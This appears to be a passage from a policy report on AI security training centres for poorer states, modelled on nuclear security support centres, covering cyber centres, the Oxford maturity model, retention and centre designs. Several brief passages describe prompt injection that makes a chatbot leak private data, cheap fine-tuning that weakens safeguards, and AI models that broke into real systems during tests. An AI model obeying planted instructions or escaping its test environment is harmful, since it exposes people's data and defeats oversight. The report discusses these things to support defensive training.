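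Suppose a ministry pays a network analyst $15,000 a year and a foreign company offers $60,000 for the same work. For a team of two dozen, the minimum at SL3, matching the offer would raise the yearly wage bill from $360,000 to $1.44 million. Analysts may not have to emigrate to take the foreign job, because they can do much network monitoring from home.

Guards and inspectors have to be on site, so a foreign employer cannot hire them remotely. The danger for a host state is that the operator of a new data centre could hire away the regulator's best inspector with a much higher salary, and the state would lose the person who was supposed to check the operator's work.

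If the fall in American job postings lasts, it could make jobs abroad less of a draw, but the growing demand for AI skills makes them more of one. Poorer states might then find it easier to keep general network staff but harder to keep the few people who can test an AI model.

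## What have cyber security training centres in poorer states achieved?

Regional cyber security centres are the closest existing counterpart to an AI security version of the nuclear support centres. Since 2018 governments have opened several, usually with a richer partner paying much of the cost. The centres have trained thousands of people in skills that AI security staff also need, such as responding to an intrusion. But most of their published results are attendance figures, and the main cross-country study of cyber capacity did not test whether foreign help raises that capacity.

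### Four regional centres

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore announced the ASEAN–Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence in 2018 and launched it in 2019. It serves the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes poorer states such as Laos and Cambodia. Singapore committed S$30 million over five years, on top of S$10 million for an earlier programme, according to the agency's *Singapore Deepens Commitment to a Secure Cyberspace Through Capacity Building*. The centre teaches mostly senior officials, in subjects such as international law, cyber strategy and legislation. By October 2021 it had held more than 30 programmes for over 900 officials, and a later count was more than 50 programmes for about 1,600. Because Singapore is rich, the centre is an example of a wealthy state training officials from poorer neighbours rather than of a poor state running its own centre.

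The ASEAN–Japan centre in Bangkok does more technical training. Japan paid for its launch in 2018 through a fund it shares with ASEAN, and a Thai government agency housed it. The centre's second phase runs from March 2023 to February 2027. In its appraisal of that phase, JICA, Japan's aid agency, cites a World Bank finding that a shortage of specialists was a main reason cyber security lagged in the region. The centre opened a new training facility in August 2025.

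One of its courses is CYDER, a practical exercise that a Japanese research institute developed for people who run government and infrastructure computer systems. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications scheduled two days of online training for December 2025 and a four-day exercise in Bangkok for March 2026. In October 2025, Singapore's digital minister said the Singapore and Bangkok centres had together had more than 4,700 participants from over 100 countries (Teo, 2025, *Opening remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at ASEAN Ministerial Conference*).

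The Latin American and Caribbean centre, LAC4, opened in Santo Domingo in the Dominican Republic in May 2022. The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) set it up as part of EU CyberNet, an EU-funded project. The centre has a digital forensics laboratory and a cyber range, which is an isolated network where trainees can practise against simulated attacks. Cybil Portal's *EU CyberNet LAC4*, an entry in a public register of cyber aid projects, lists the centre's first-year activities. They include courses on forensics and on finding weaknesses in IT systems, a Caribbean exercise, and help for Guyana in writing and testing a national response plan. The list also includes a scoping visit and the signing of a memorandum, so the number of activities is higher than the number of courses.

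LAC4 has 16 member states, but it has not become the institution its founders planned. The European Commission's *Cyber competence centre for Latin America and Caribbean inaugurated* (2022) says the aim was to make it an independent multinational organisation by 2025. In February 2026, RIA's *EU CyberNet moves east* still described it as an RIA project. An EU grant of €1.4 million covered September 2025 to 1 December 2026.

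The founders also hoped to earn some money. A statement by Germany, the Dominican Republic, Estonia and Luxembourg (2021) proposed selling course places to small and medium-sized firms. Fees could supplement a grant but are unlikely to replace it. At €500 a place, LAC4 would have to sell about 2,200 places a year to match the EU grant, several times the number of practitioners the EU expected it to train.

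France, Slovenia and Montenegro founded the Western Balkans Cyber Capacity Centre in Podgorica, Montenegro. It held seven courses between May 2023 and June 2024 and planned 11 more by the end of 2024. In June 2024 it spent three days training 17 senior officials to teach "cyber hygiene", the everyday habits that keep accounts and devices safe (ReSPA, *ToT CyberHygiene*, 2024). Three days may be enough to prepare someone to teach that subject, but it is not enough to prepare them to teach incident response.

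The Podgorica centre has gone further than LAC4 towards independence. Gradski's *MPA* reports the signing of a headquarters agreement that makes it the first international organisation based in Montenegro. A change of government in one founding state should therefore harm the centre less than it would harm a national project, although the founders still have to pay for it.

| Centre | Founders and money | Main subjects | Output on record |
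|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore; S$30 million over five years | Policy, law and strategy | About 1,600 officials in over 50 programmes |
| Bangkok | Japan and Thailand | Technical defence | Over 4,700 people, together with Singapore |
| Santo Domingo | EU and Estonia; €1.4 million for 15 months | Incident response, strategy, infrastructure | Over 500 practitioners expected in 15 months |
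| Podgorica | France, Slovenia and Montenegro | Cyber security, cybercrime, diplomacy | Seven courses by June 2024 |

The European Union's *LAC4 Latin American and Caribbean Cyber Competence Centre* lists "Over 500 practitioners benefited" under the heading "Expected achievements", so the figure is a target despite the past tense. RIA's much larger total of 13,000 participants covers all of EU CyberNet, which has worked in more than 100 countries.

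None of these totals separates one-day seminars from weeks of technical practice, or covers what trainees did afterwards. The Podgorica centre has given its region a tool that could help measure the effects of training. In June 2024 it donated Diagonal, a diagnostic program written by the French gendarmerie, to the six countries of the Western Balkans and taught officials to use it, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Regional conference of the Western Balkans Cyber Capacity Center (WB3C)* (2024). Officials can use the program to rate their own administrations and track progress. If they rated each ministry before and after its staff attended a course, the centre would have a rough measure of whether practice there had changed.

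All four hosts are middle-income or rich countries, so their record provides little evidence about running a centre in one of the poorest states, where the electricity supply, internet connection and local teaching staff may be much weaker.

### Assessing a country with the Oxford model

Donors and governments often begin with a review under the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford published in 2014. The model divides national capacity into five dimensions: policy and strategy; culture and society; education, training and skills; law and regulation; and standards and technology. Each dimension contains several factors, which contain narrower "aspects". Reviewers place each aspect at one of five stages: start-up (1), formative (2), established (3), strategic (4) or dynamic (5).

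In a review, as described in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building* by Creese, Dutton and colleagues, two to four reviewers read what is available about the country, then visit for three or four days. They hold about ten two-hour discussions with groups of five to 15 people. Ministries, police, companies, universities and the teams that respond to cyber incidents, for example, meet in separate groups. At least two groups discuss each dimension, so the reviewers can compare answers. The reviewers give more weight to the most credible evidence than to the most common opinion, and fill any gaps with documents or further interviews.

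The government then checks every rating, and the reviewers and officials must agree on the result before the government publishes it. This step can add a year. It corrects mistakes and makes the government more likely to use the report, but it also lets officials influence their own ratings.

A factor's formal rating equals the stage of its weakest aspect. If a country has reached stage 3 on one aspect of training and stage 1 on another, the factor is rated 1, although the average is 2. This rule stops a good university course from hiding the absence of any training for working staff, but it can also hide progress on other aspects until the weakest one improves.

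The model is useful for deciding where to look, but a workforce plan needs more detail. A government can't work out from a low rating for training how many network analysts its tax office lacks. The IAEA's worksheets for nuclear support centres collect details about particular jobs and equipment from each organisation, so they take longer to complete but are more useful for designing courses.

Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) report in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* that the GCSCC and its partners had used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries. They estimate that the scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars of donor spending, and they object to treating a score as a measure of how well people are protected. The reviewers hear mainly from officials and other experts. A country can score well for public awareness because it has a national campaign, even if few people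 heard the campaign or understood its language.

Albayaydh and Flechais base their criticism largely on fieldwork about smart-home devices in Jordan, where household members often did not know what a camera recorded or where to complain. Training government staff is quite different, but training scores could have the same weakness, since a national course may officially exist even if hardly anyone from the provinces attends. Among other remedies, the two researchers suggest adding a few inexpensive questions about ordinary users to existing reviews. A government could similarly ask where its trainees work.

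### Whether foreign help raises capacity

Creese and colleagues used the Oxford reviews to look for benefits of cyber capacity across 73 countries. They averaged each country's ratings into one score between 1 and 5. The mean score was 1.67, and 58 countries had an average score below 2, the formative stage. Only eight of the countries were low-income.

National income per person and the number of internet users explained most of the variation in scores. Together with the share of people online, they accounted for 68 percent of it. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of income was 0.22, so a country twice as rich as another would score about 0.15 points higher (0.22 × ln 2) if the two were otherwise alike. The paper describes 0.22 as the effect of a 1 percent rise in income, which overstates the relationship about a hundredfold.

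The second set of regressions tested whether countries with higher scores had better results, after allowing for wealth, the number of internet users and the share of people online.

| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one more point of capacity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed software | 40 | 18 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Computers meeting malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower | No |
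| Individuals' use of technology (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher | Yes |
| Business use of technology (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.60 higher | Yes |
| Government use of technology (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.69 higher | Yes |

The malware result matters most for security, but it is inconclusive. The standard error was nearly as large as the estimate, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The data also come only from computers running Microsoft's security products, which leaves out many users of pirated software. The results are clearer for how much people use technology and whether they pay for it. Improvements in these are desirable, but they don't measure how many attacks succeed.

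Creese and colleagues describe these links as the impact of capacity, but they compared countries at roughly one point in time, which cannot establish cause. The cause may run in the opposite direction, because a state whose businesses rely on the internet has more reason to build cyber capacity. A competent civil service could also produce both the capacity and the outcomes linked to it.

The regressions also did not include foreign aid, so they could not distinguish a country that improved after a donor's course from one that improved on its own. A companion study of 78 countries, *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building* (Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, 2021), found that some countries had more or less cybersecurity capacity than their development would predict. Comparing the help those countries received would be a natural next step.

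The effect of help is easier to test in Latin America, because reviewers have assessed the region more than once. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank published regional reports based on the Oxford model in 2016, 2020 and December 2025. LAC4 opened between the second and the third. A researcher could compare how scores changed in states that sent many people to LAC4 and in similar states that sent few. Any difference might have other causes, because governments keen to improve their cyber security are more likely to send people, and other donors were working in the region at the same time.

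Evaluators of individual projects face more basic problems. GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* reports that the field lacks agreement on whom projects are meant to help, what results to expect and which data would measure them. The GCSCC began work on a common framework after a 2023 conference in Accra, where donors and practitioners promised to measure results better, but warned that it probably could not deliver everything it had proposed without more money or outside help. GCSCC's *Driving impact* records that practitioners at the same conference complained that evaluation lacked funding and long-term data.

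Better monitoring takes staff time as well as money. Britain used a method called "Actor-Based Change" in its overseas cyber programme. The UK government's *Annual Review (20/21 Ver.)* found it invaluable for uniting partners behind a common approach, but much more labour-intensive than ordinary monitoring. A centre with a handful of employees would struggle to use it for every course.

Experts from Cyber4Dev, an earlier EU programme, at least examined each priority country's cyber security, identified the gaps and drew up a training plan before they taught anyone. RIA's *International projects* reports 235 courses and more than 7,000 participants between 2018 and March 2022, on a total budget of €11.05 million. That is at most about €1,600 per participant, since the budget also paid for advice and another year of work. The same crude calculation gives about €2,800 per practitioner for the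 LAC4 grant. Judging which programme was better value would also require some measure of what people learned.

### Coordinating donors, and losing one

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) brings together governments, companies, universities and others that give or receive this kind of help. It has more than 260 participants (GFCE, 2025). In 2025 it set up a steering committee through which members provide direction, and in March of that year it signed a cooperation agreement with EU CyberNet. Its plan for 2025–2027 includes performance indicators with reviews twice a year. The GFCE has a coordinating role like that of the IAEA's network of nuclear centres, but its members also include companies and other non-state bodies.

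Donors have good tools for seeing what others are doing. Anyone can search the Cybil Portal for projects by country or subject, whereas the IAEA keeps its database of nuclear centres on a site for registered users. RIA has built a map of EU-funded cyber projects for the European Commission, partly to avoid paying for the same work twice. But these records cover projects better than institutions. Cybil lists the LAC4 project as "finished" in August 2025, although the centre continued under a new grant.

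The World Bank's cyber trust fund lets donors pool money as well as information. Several governments pay into a fund of this type and the Bank administers it, so a recipient doesn't have to negotiate with each donor. The UK government's *Cyber and Tech Security Programme case study* says Britain led the fund's creation, following its work with Commonwealth countries in 2018–2020. The World Bank has also carried out Oxford reviews, including one of Zambia in 2017, so it is well placed to connect a country's assessment with money to act on it.

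Pooling also protects recipients when a donor leaves, as the United States did in 2025. The Cipher Brief's *How Trump's Foreign Aid Freeze Could Set Back U.S. Cybersecurity* reports cuts to cyber assistance from the US Agency for International Development and the State Department's cyber bureau. The United States had also been preparing to help governments assess undersea cable plans and choose safe suppliers. Experts quoted in the article feared that the United States would lose capable partners, because joint exercises teach foreign officials to share information quickly in a crisis.

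The four regional centres were less exposed to the loss of American money because their founders were Asian and European governments and the EU. In August 2025 the European Commission chose RIA and Germany's development agency to run EU CyberNet for three more years, and extended its work to the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. This did not necessarily replace what the Americans had paid for, because a country that lost a cable project gains little from a place on an incident response course.

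### Keeping trained officials

Attendance totals do not measure how many trainees later left for private or foreign employers. Governments have several ways to try to retain trainees.

A service bond is a contract in which an employee who receives training promises to stay for a fixed period or repay the cost. It suits a long, expensive degree better than a short course. If a course cost €2,800, the average under the LAC4 grant, an analyst whose pay rose from $15,000 to $60,000 a year could repay it from about one month's extra salary, or the new employer might pay it. A much larger penalty would keep staff longer, but it could put off good applicants, and a government would find it hard to collect from someone who had moved abroad.

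Higher pay deals with the cause more directly. A ministry does not have to match a foreign offer, because some people prefer to stay near their families or value public service. Doubling the pay of five analysts who each earn $15,000 would cost $75,000 a year. But the state has to find this money every year, and a 15-month training grant is a poor way to fund permanent salaries. Other civil servants may demand the same rise.

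States can instead share specialists. In October 2024, ASEAN opened a regional computer emergency response team in the same premises as the Singapore centre. Philstar Tech (2024) put the cost of running it at $10.1 million. Malaysia was the first overall coordinator, and the role passes to another member each year. Singapore leads the team's system for sharing information.

Such a regional team can give a small country access to expertise that it could not employ full-time. It cannot replace national staff, because somebody in the affected ministry must still disconnect infected machines and restore data. Rotating the coordinator's job each year spreads experience among the member countries, but each coordinator has to hand over soon after learning the job. If the team paid much more than national ministries, it could also draw away the few experts its poorest members have.

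### AI in the courses and assessments

The EU's plan for LAC4 from September 2025 to December 2026 lists training for incident response teams and for the energy, telecommunications, finance, transport and water sectors, along with advice on laws and strategies, but it does not name AI security as a subject. RIA's priorities for the second phase of EU CyberNet are similarly general. An instructor could still have covered AI within one of these courses.

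The GCSCC has made AI part of its assessments, with an "AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric" named in its *All Pages*. It presented the subject at a United Nations counter-terrorism event in New York in December 2025, and in March 2026 it published lessons from national AI readiness assessments in Mongolia. Assessments do not train anyone, though they can help a government decide what to teach.

A single AI readiness score can also mislead planners. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven leading indexes whose average correlation was only 33 to 47 percent. A country could score well on one index and poorly on another, partly because a national average hides differences between cities and rural areas.

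Existing courses teach much of what is needed to monitor networks and respond to incidents, but less of what is needed to test a deployed AI model. An exercise such as CYDER could be a starting point, because its trainees already practise dealing with an attack on an organisation's systems. Instructors could add a chatbot connected to fictional tax records and begin the attack with a document containing hidden instructions for the chatbot. Trainees would have to notice that the chatbot was releasing private data, cut its access to the records and work out what had leaked.

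## Would training centres on the nuclear model suit AI security?

Parts of the nuclear model would suit AI security, but few poorer states are likely to need a purpose-built national centre. The IAEA's planning method should transfer well because it starts with the jobs to be done and the gaps to be filled, rather than with a building. Regional and virtual centres also look promising. The biggest difference is that AI security staff can change employers more easily than nuclear guards, and some of their skills go out of date within a year or two.

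### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear field

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are about inspection, not training. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA's safeguards the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally. It warns that an AI agency could copy the IAEA's form but lack the knowledge that nuclear inspections rely on.

Critics of an IAEA for AI say that states disagree about the risks of AI, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the key states largely agree that advanced AI could threaten their security, that the computation needed to produce a model is large enough to monitor, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The first two criticisms matter much less for a training centre. States that disagree about catastrophic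 risk can still agree on preventing the theft of tax records, and teaching security does not require measuring anyone's models.

RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, came closer to proposing training when it suggested that an international AI agency could build capacity in less advanced countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear safety through education, training and other work. Nuclear safety work aims to prevent accidents, so this precedent leaves open how to train people to prevent theft and sabotage.

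*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes an IAEA-like body to oversee AI chips. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, wants poorer states to have their own institutions for testing models and auditing records, so that they can govern the system as well as use it. These institutions would need testers and inspectors, and a centre could train them.

None of these proposals appears to take nuclear security support centres as its model, so the comparison that follows is a new one.

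The existing institution nearest to this model is the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which has no nuclear origin and grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya at the United Nations. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, and the network planned blueprints for countries without a centre, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that 19 countries and organisations signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July.

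This network resembles the IAEA's, but much of its work helps people use AI. A Saudi member's programme, for example, taught AI skills to 6,000 women in a year. Fudan University's centre in Shanghai has taught officials from poorer countries about "security governance", which sounds closer to policy than to defending servers.

Two other new projects also focus on governance. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), has opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. In June 2026, a peacekeeping training centre in Accra began a project on AI and cyber security governance, with Japanese funding and in partnership with the UN Development Programme, according to allAfrica (2026). Either could be a useful partner for an AI security centre, but somebody would still have to write and teach the technical courses.

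### Standards, authorities and private owners

Nuclear instructors can base their courses on the IAEA's security guidance, but AI has no agreed equivalent. The Next Web (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel noted more than 40 frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested. If a centre's two donors followed different frameworks, its courses could contradict each other.

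This is a smaller problem for a training centre than for an inspectorate, because instructors can work from a sound description of the job and don't need a rule that an inspected party accepts. RAND's security levels already describe many of the measures, and ordinary cyber security standards cover most of the rest. The IAEA tested support centres for years before it published an official guide to them. But the IAEA had staff who could revise the guide, and an AI centre would need an organisation to revise its curriculum.

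The lack of a responsible authority is harder to work around. The IAEA tells states to assign security duties in law before they consider a centre. A poorer state may not have decided whether its cyber agency, its data protection regulator or the tax office itself must test the tax office's chatbot. Training will not help inspectors much if they have no legal right to enter a data centre or see a supplier's records.

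A state can solve this by extending the duties of an existing agency instead of creating a new ministry. For instance, Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency held a three-day workshop on AI and cyber security with UNIDIR in November 2026 (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR and Malaysia join forces on AI and cybersecurity*). A state with no such agency could begin with a short course for the officials who will draft the law. It would be unwise to train inspectors for years in the hope that the law will follow.

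Private firms hold most valuable model weights, but this does not rule out a government training centre. Private companies also run many American nuclear plants, and their regulator requires them to train their guards as a condition of the licence. However, an AI firm operating in a poorer state is usually foreign and may not hold a comparable licence that the state could revoke.

A separate RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules. It identifies four foundations: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. A training centre can strengthen the first and supply people for the checks, but it cannot write the requirements or punish a company that ignores them.

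The host state has the most influence before it approves a data centre. It could make the permit conditional on training places for public inspectors and regular access to the site. A small country may find this difficult, because the company can threaten to build in a neighbouring country instead. That threat would be weaker if neighbouring countries agreed to set the same conditions.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also favours working through companies. In an interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026), he doubted that anyone could govern AI in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred to seek minimum guarantees from leading firms, much as the IAEA works with Russia's reactor company, Rosatom. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, since Rosatom belongs to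 a state that can order it to cooperate, while Ghana cannot order an American AI company to do so.

Some AI firms are willing to talk to security specialists from other fields. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to arrange meetings and consultations with nuclear experts in 2025. The resulting report by VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, recommends permanent channels between AI firms and nuclear experts. The talks were about the danger that AI poses to nuclear security, but the same channels could carry advice on guarding data centres.

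### Skills that date and staff who leave

An officer who learns to search a vehicle can use that skill for many years, but a person who tests AI models may find that last year's tests miss the newest attacks. Rules for granting access, keeping records and handling an incident change more slowly, so a centre could teach them in a long first course and cover new attacks in short annual refresher courses. A donor that paid only for the first course would leave the centre to provide the refresher courses, which are the harder part.

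People trained in AI security also have more choice of employer than nuclear guards do. Service bonds and higher pay may keep them in their jobs longer, though the regional cyber centres have published little evidence on how well either works.

A simple calculation shows how much departures matter. As an illustration, not an estimate for any country, suppose a centre trains O people a year and a share t of the trained workforce leaves each year. The workforce, W, grows until as many people leave as arrive. At that point t × W = O, so W = O/t.

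With 60 trainees a year, the workforce settles at 600 if 10 percent leave each year and at 200 if 30 percent leave. If 30 percent leave and the skills of another 25 percent go out of date each year without retraining, the up-to-date workforce loses 55 percent a year and settles at 60/0.55, or about 109.

| New trainees a year | Leave each year | Fall out of date each year | Up-to-date staff in the long run |
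|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | None, because of refresher courses | 600 |
| 60 | 30% | None, because of refresher courses | 200 |
| 60 | 30% | 25% | 109 |
| 120 | 30% | 25% | 218 |
| 60 | 10% | 25% | 171 |

Doubling the centre's places would raise the figure from 109 to 218. Refresher courses alone would raise it to 200 and better retention alone to 171, but the two together would raise it to 600. To reach 600 through extra places alone, the centre would have to train 330 new people a year.

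Keeping 200 people up to date would take 50 refresher places a year, but 50 extra places on the first course would produce the same number of up-to-date staff. Refreshers are the better choice only if they are cheaper, which they should be if they last a week and the first course lasts months. Extra first-course places also leave employers with a larger wage bill. With 110 new trainees a year, 30 percent of staff leaving each year and no refreshers, about 367 people would be on the payroll, 167 of them with outdated skills.

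The benefit of retention takes time to appear. If the centre starts with nobody and keeps everyone's skills current, after five years it will have about 246 people if 10 percent leave each year, and about 166 if 30 percent leave. That difference of 80 people grows to 400 in the long run. An evaluator who visits at the end of a five-year project could easily conclude that retention hardly matters.

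The result also depends on whether one counts the ministry's workforce or the country's. Suppose a ministry loses 30 percent of its trained staff each year, but two-thirds of them go to local banks and hospitals, where they do similar work. If only 10 percent of all trained people leave the country or the profession each year, the ministry will have 200 of them and the country 600. A finance minister who judged the centre by the ministry's staff list alone would overlook the other 400. The ministry would still have a problem, though, particularly if the people it lost were inspectors.

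### Teaching attack along with defence

People who test an AI system have to know how to attack it. A lesson on finding hidden instructions in a document also teaches trainees how to write them. Nuclear trainers in Beijing accept a similar risk when they let trainees climb fences to see what sets off the sensors.

Ordinary courses probably add little danger, because much of their material is already public. Gomes cites 2024 research that weakened a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A criminal can read that research without taking a course, but a hospital that adapts a model may not know that further training can weaken the model's safeguards.

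A national course does not need to cover more sensitive knowledge, such as the layout of a particular data centre or unpatched software flaws. The operator can teach its own staff about these on site. A centre can also vet applicants, keep its practice network separate from the internet and record what trainees do on it.

Vetting individual trainees does not help if their employer misuses the training. A security agency that spies on journalists could immediately use what its staff learned in a course on network intrusion. Donors should therefore examine an agency's legal powers and past conduct before considering its nominees, and may sometimes have to choose a university or hospital group instead.

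### What AI tools can take over

AI models can already sort security alerts, look for flaws in software and suggest repairs, so a state may need fewer people than its first survey indicates. But the strongest tools do not reach everyone at the same time. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to secure their software, because of the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

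In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards can also hinder defenders, since a technician testing a ministry's server may ask the same questions as someone trying to break into it. Downloadable models avoid this restriction, but their cyber security skills lag some months behind.

This gives a support centre a possible job that the nuclear centres never had. An AI company that wants to know who is using its strongest defensive model would find it easier to vet one national centre than 40 ministries and hospitals. The centre could then run the model for those bodies and pass on the results. It would hold a list of weaknesses across the whole government, so it would need better protection than most of the bodies it served.

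A training centre would also need someone to supervise its AI tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A training centre that ran AI agents on a badly isolated practice network could repeat the mistake.

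The need for local knowledge is another limit. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel, users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. Tests written with native speakers let a country check how a system behaves in its own languages. A centre in Accra could write such tests for Twi or Ewe better than most foreign suppliers. If AI takes over more of the routine alert sorting, the centre should probably move training places from that work to local testing and incident response.

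### Four designs for three kinds of state

The choice of design depends on whether a state hosts closed weights, adapts downloadable models or only uses AI services from abroad. Few states are likely to host closed weights. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. The count leaves out private data centres, and a country with the chips may still host no closed weights.

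| Design | Hosts closed weights | Adapts downloadable models | Only uses services from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | Possible, if there are several sites to protect | Only in a large country | Hard to justify |
| "Virtual" centre | Useful first step | Good fit | Good fit |
| Regional centre with a response team | Good for common skills | Good fit | Good fit |
| Placements abroad | Important for inspectors and senior responders | Useful for future instructors | Useful for one or two testers |

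**A national centre** lets a state control its courses, teach in its own languages and discuss its weaknesses in private, but it needs a steady supply of trainees. Suppose a centre can hold ten courses a year for 15 people each. A country that needs 20 new people a year would fill fewer than two of those courses, or more likely hold several half-empty ones. In its early years, even the Beijing centre, in a country with dozens of reactors, trained at most half as many people as it had room for.

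A "virtual" centre avoids most of the building costs. The cyber agency could keep the list of courses, a university could teach model testing, and a bank could lend the people who handle its own incidents. The arrangement is fragile because everyone involved has another job, and the bank's staff will not be teaching when the bank is under attack. The state should therefore pay for at least a coordinator and some of the instructors' time.

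States that only use foreign AI services should also train the people who buy them. NPSGlobal's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* makes this argument about military AI. It predicts that most states will buy and integrate such systems rather than develop them, and recommends training in acquisition, auditing and response. A health ministry is in much the same position. Unless its contract requires the supplier to report a breach and share the records, even a good analyst will have little evidence to work with.

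A regional centre can offer specialised courses that a small country could not fill on its own. Eight states that each need to train 12 people a year would send 96, enough for separate classes in testing, monitoring and incident response. A shared response team would also help keep skills current, because instructors could spend part of the year working on real incidents and use them in their teaching.

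Tanzania's offer to maintain its neighbours' detectors followed similar logic. Shared help is in one way easier to provide in AI security, because a responder can study a system's records from another country without carrying a radioactive source across a border. As with the detectors, the members would have to agree in advance whom the team helps first, since one group of attackers may hit several of them in the same week.

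In a related proposal by Gomes, small states would pool experts to check AI chips, as they already pool them in the regional bodies that distribute internet addresses. The African Telecommunications Union, which agreed in July 2026 to work with the UN's digital technology office on AI capacity, could host a regional centre in Africa. The UN Secretary-General has called for a global fund for AI capacity in developing countries, according to the UN's *News and Resources*. Such a fund would help a regional centre most if it paid instructors' salaries for ten years, which project grants seldom do.

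Placements would send people to work for some months at an AI company or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models. Of the four designs, only placements are likely to provide the experience of state attackers that RAND expects in a senior team. There would be few places, and the host would have good reason to keep a foreign trainee away from its most valuable weights. The host might also hire the best trainees. Their home employers could reduce that risk by choosing people who want to teach and keeping their jobs open at a higher grade.

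Existing schemes serve other purposes. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a UNIDIR fellowship that teaches women diplomats about AI. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* reports that Cisco and Oracle promised skills training through the UN-backed network of centres. An Indian diplomat told the February meeting on the network that India offers foreigners around 10,000 fully funded places a year at about 100 institutes. Some of the courses cover AI, and India plans to add more. These schemes provide courses rather than jobs, but a poorer state could use them to prepare candidates for a placement.

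The designs work best in combination. A state that adapts models or only uses them could begin with a "virtual" centre at home and send people to a regional one for specialised courses. A state that hosts closed weights would also need placements, because the operators its inspectors deal with will know far more than they do. A state can put off opening a national building until its "virtual" centre regularly turns people away.

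### Could rival powers run a centre together?

China and the United States built a nuclear training centre together, but official cooperation there lapsed within a few years. Thorpe thinks a similar project would be extremely difficult today. An AI security centre would probably be even harder to build.

*Keep your enemies safer*, a study of how states share nuclear safety and security methods, helps explain why rivals have sometimes helped each other and sometimes not. The usual explanations concern political drawbacks and the risk of spreading weapons. The study argues that the technology also matters. Sharing complex methods requires close technical cooperation, because scientists must build trust first.

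An American instructor who explained how a laboratory protects model weights at the highest security levels, including how it stops its own staff from copying them, would also be telling Chinese colleagues which obstacles a thief has to overcome. A mock bunker helped in Beijing because it avoided exposing a real one. A mock AI laboratory would offer less protection, since rival companies use similar chips and software, and a weakness in the mock laboratory might also exist in a real one.

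The basic skills are much less sensitive. Neither power loses anything by teaching a Laotian hospital to install updates, spot a break-in and restore its records. Each could send its own instructors to the same centre in a third country and pay for its own courses, without the two managing the centre jointly. The UN-backed network might provide a setting, though the 14 countries that had nominated institutions by February 2026 included China but not the United States.

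The host would have to watch for sales promotion in the courses, because both powers have AI companies looking for customers. It should own the teaching material and buy the equipment itself, so that trainees learn on more than one supplier's systems. It also needs local instructors who can teach every course. Otherwise, if one power withdrew, as the United States did from the work in Beijing, the centre would lose the half of the courses that power taught.
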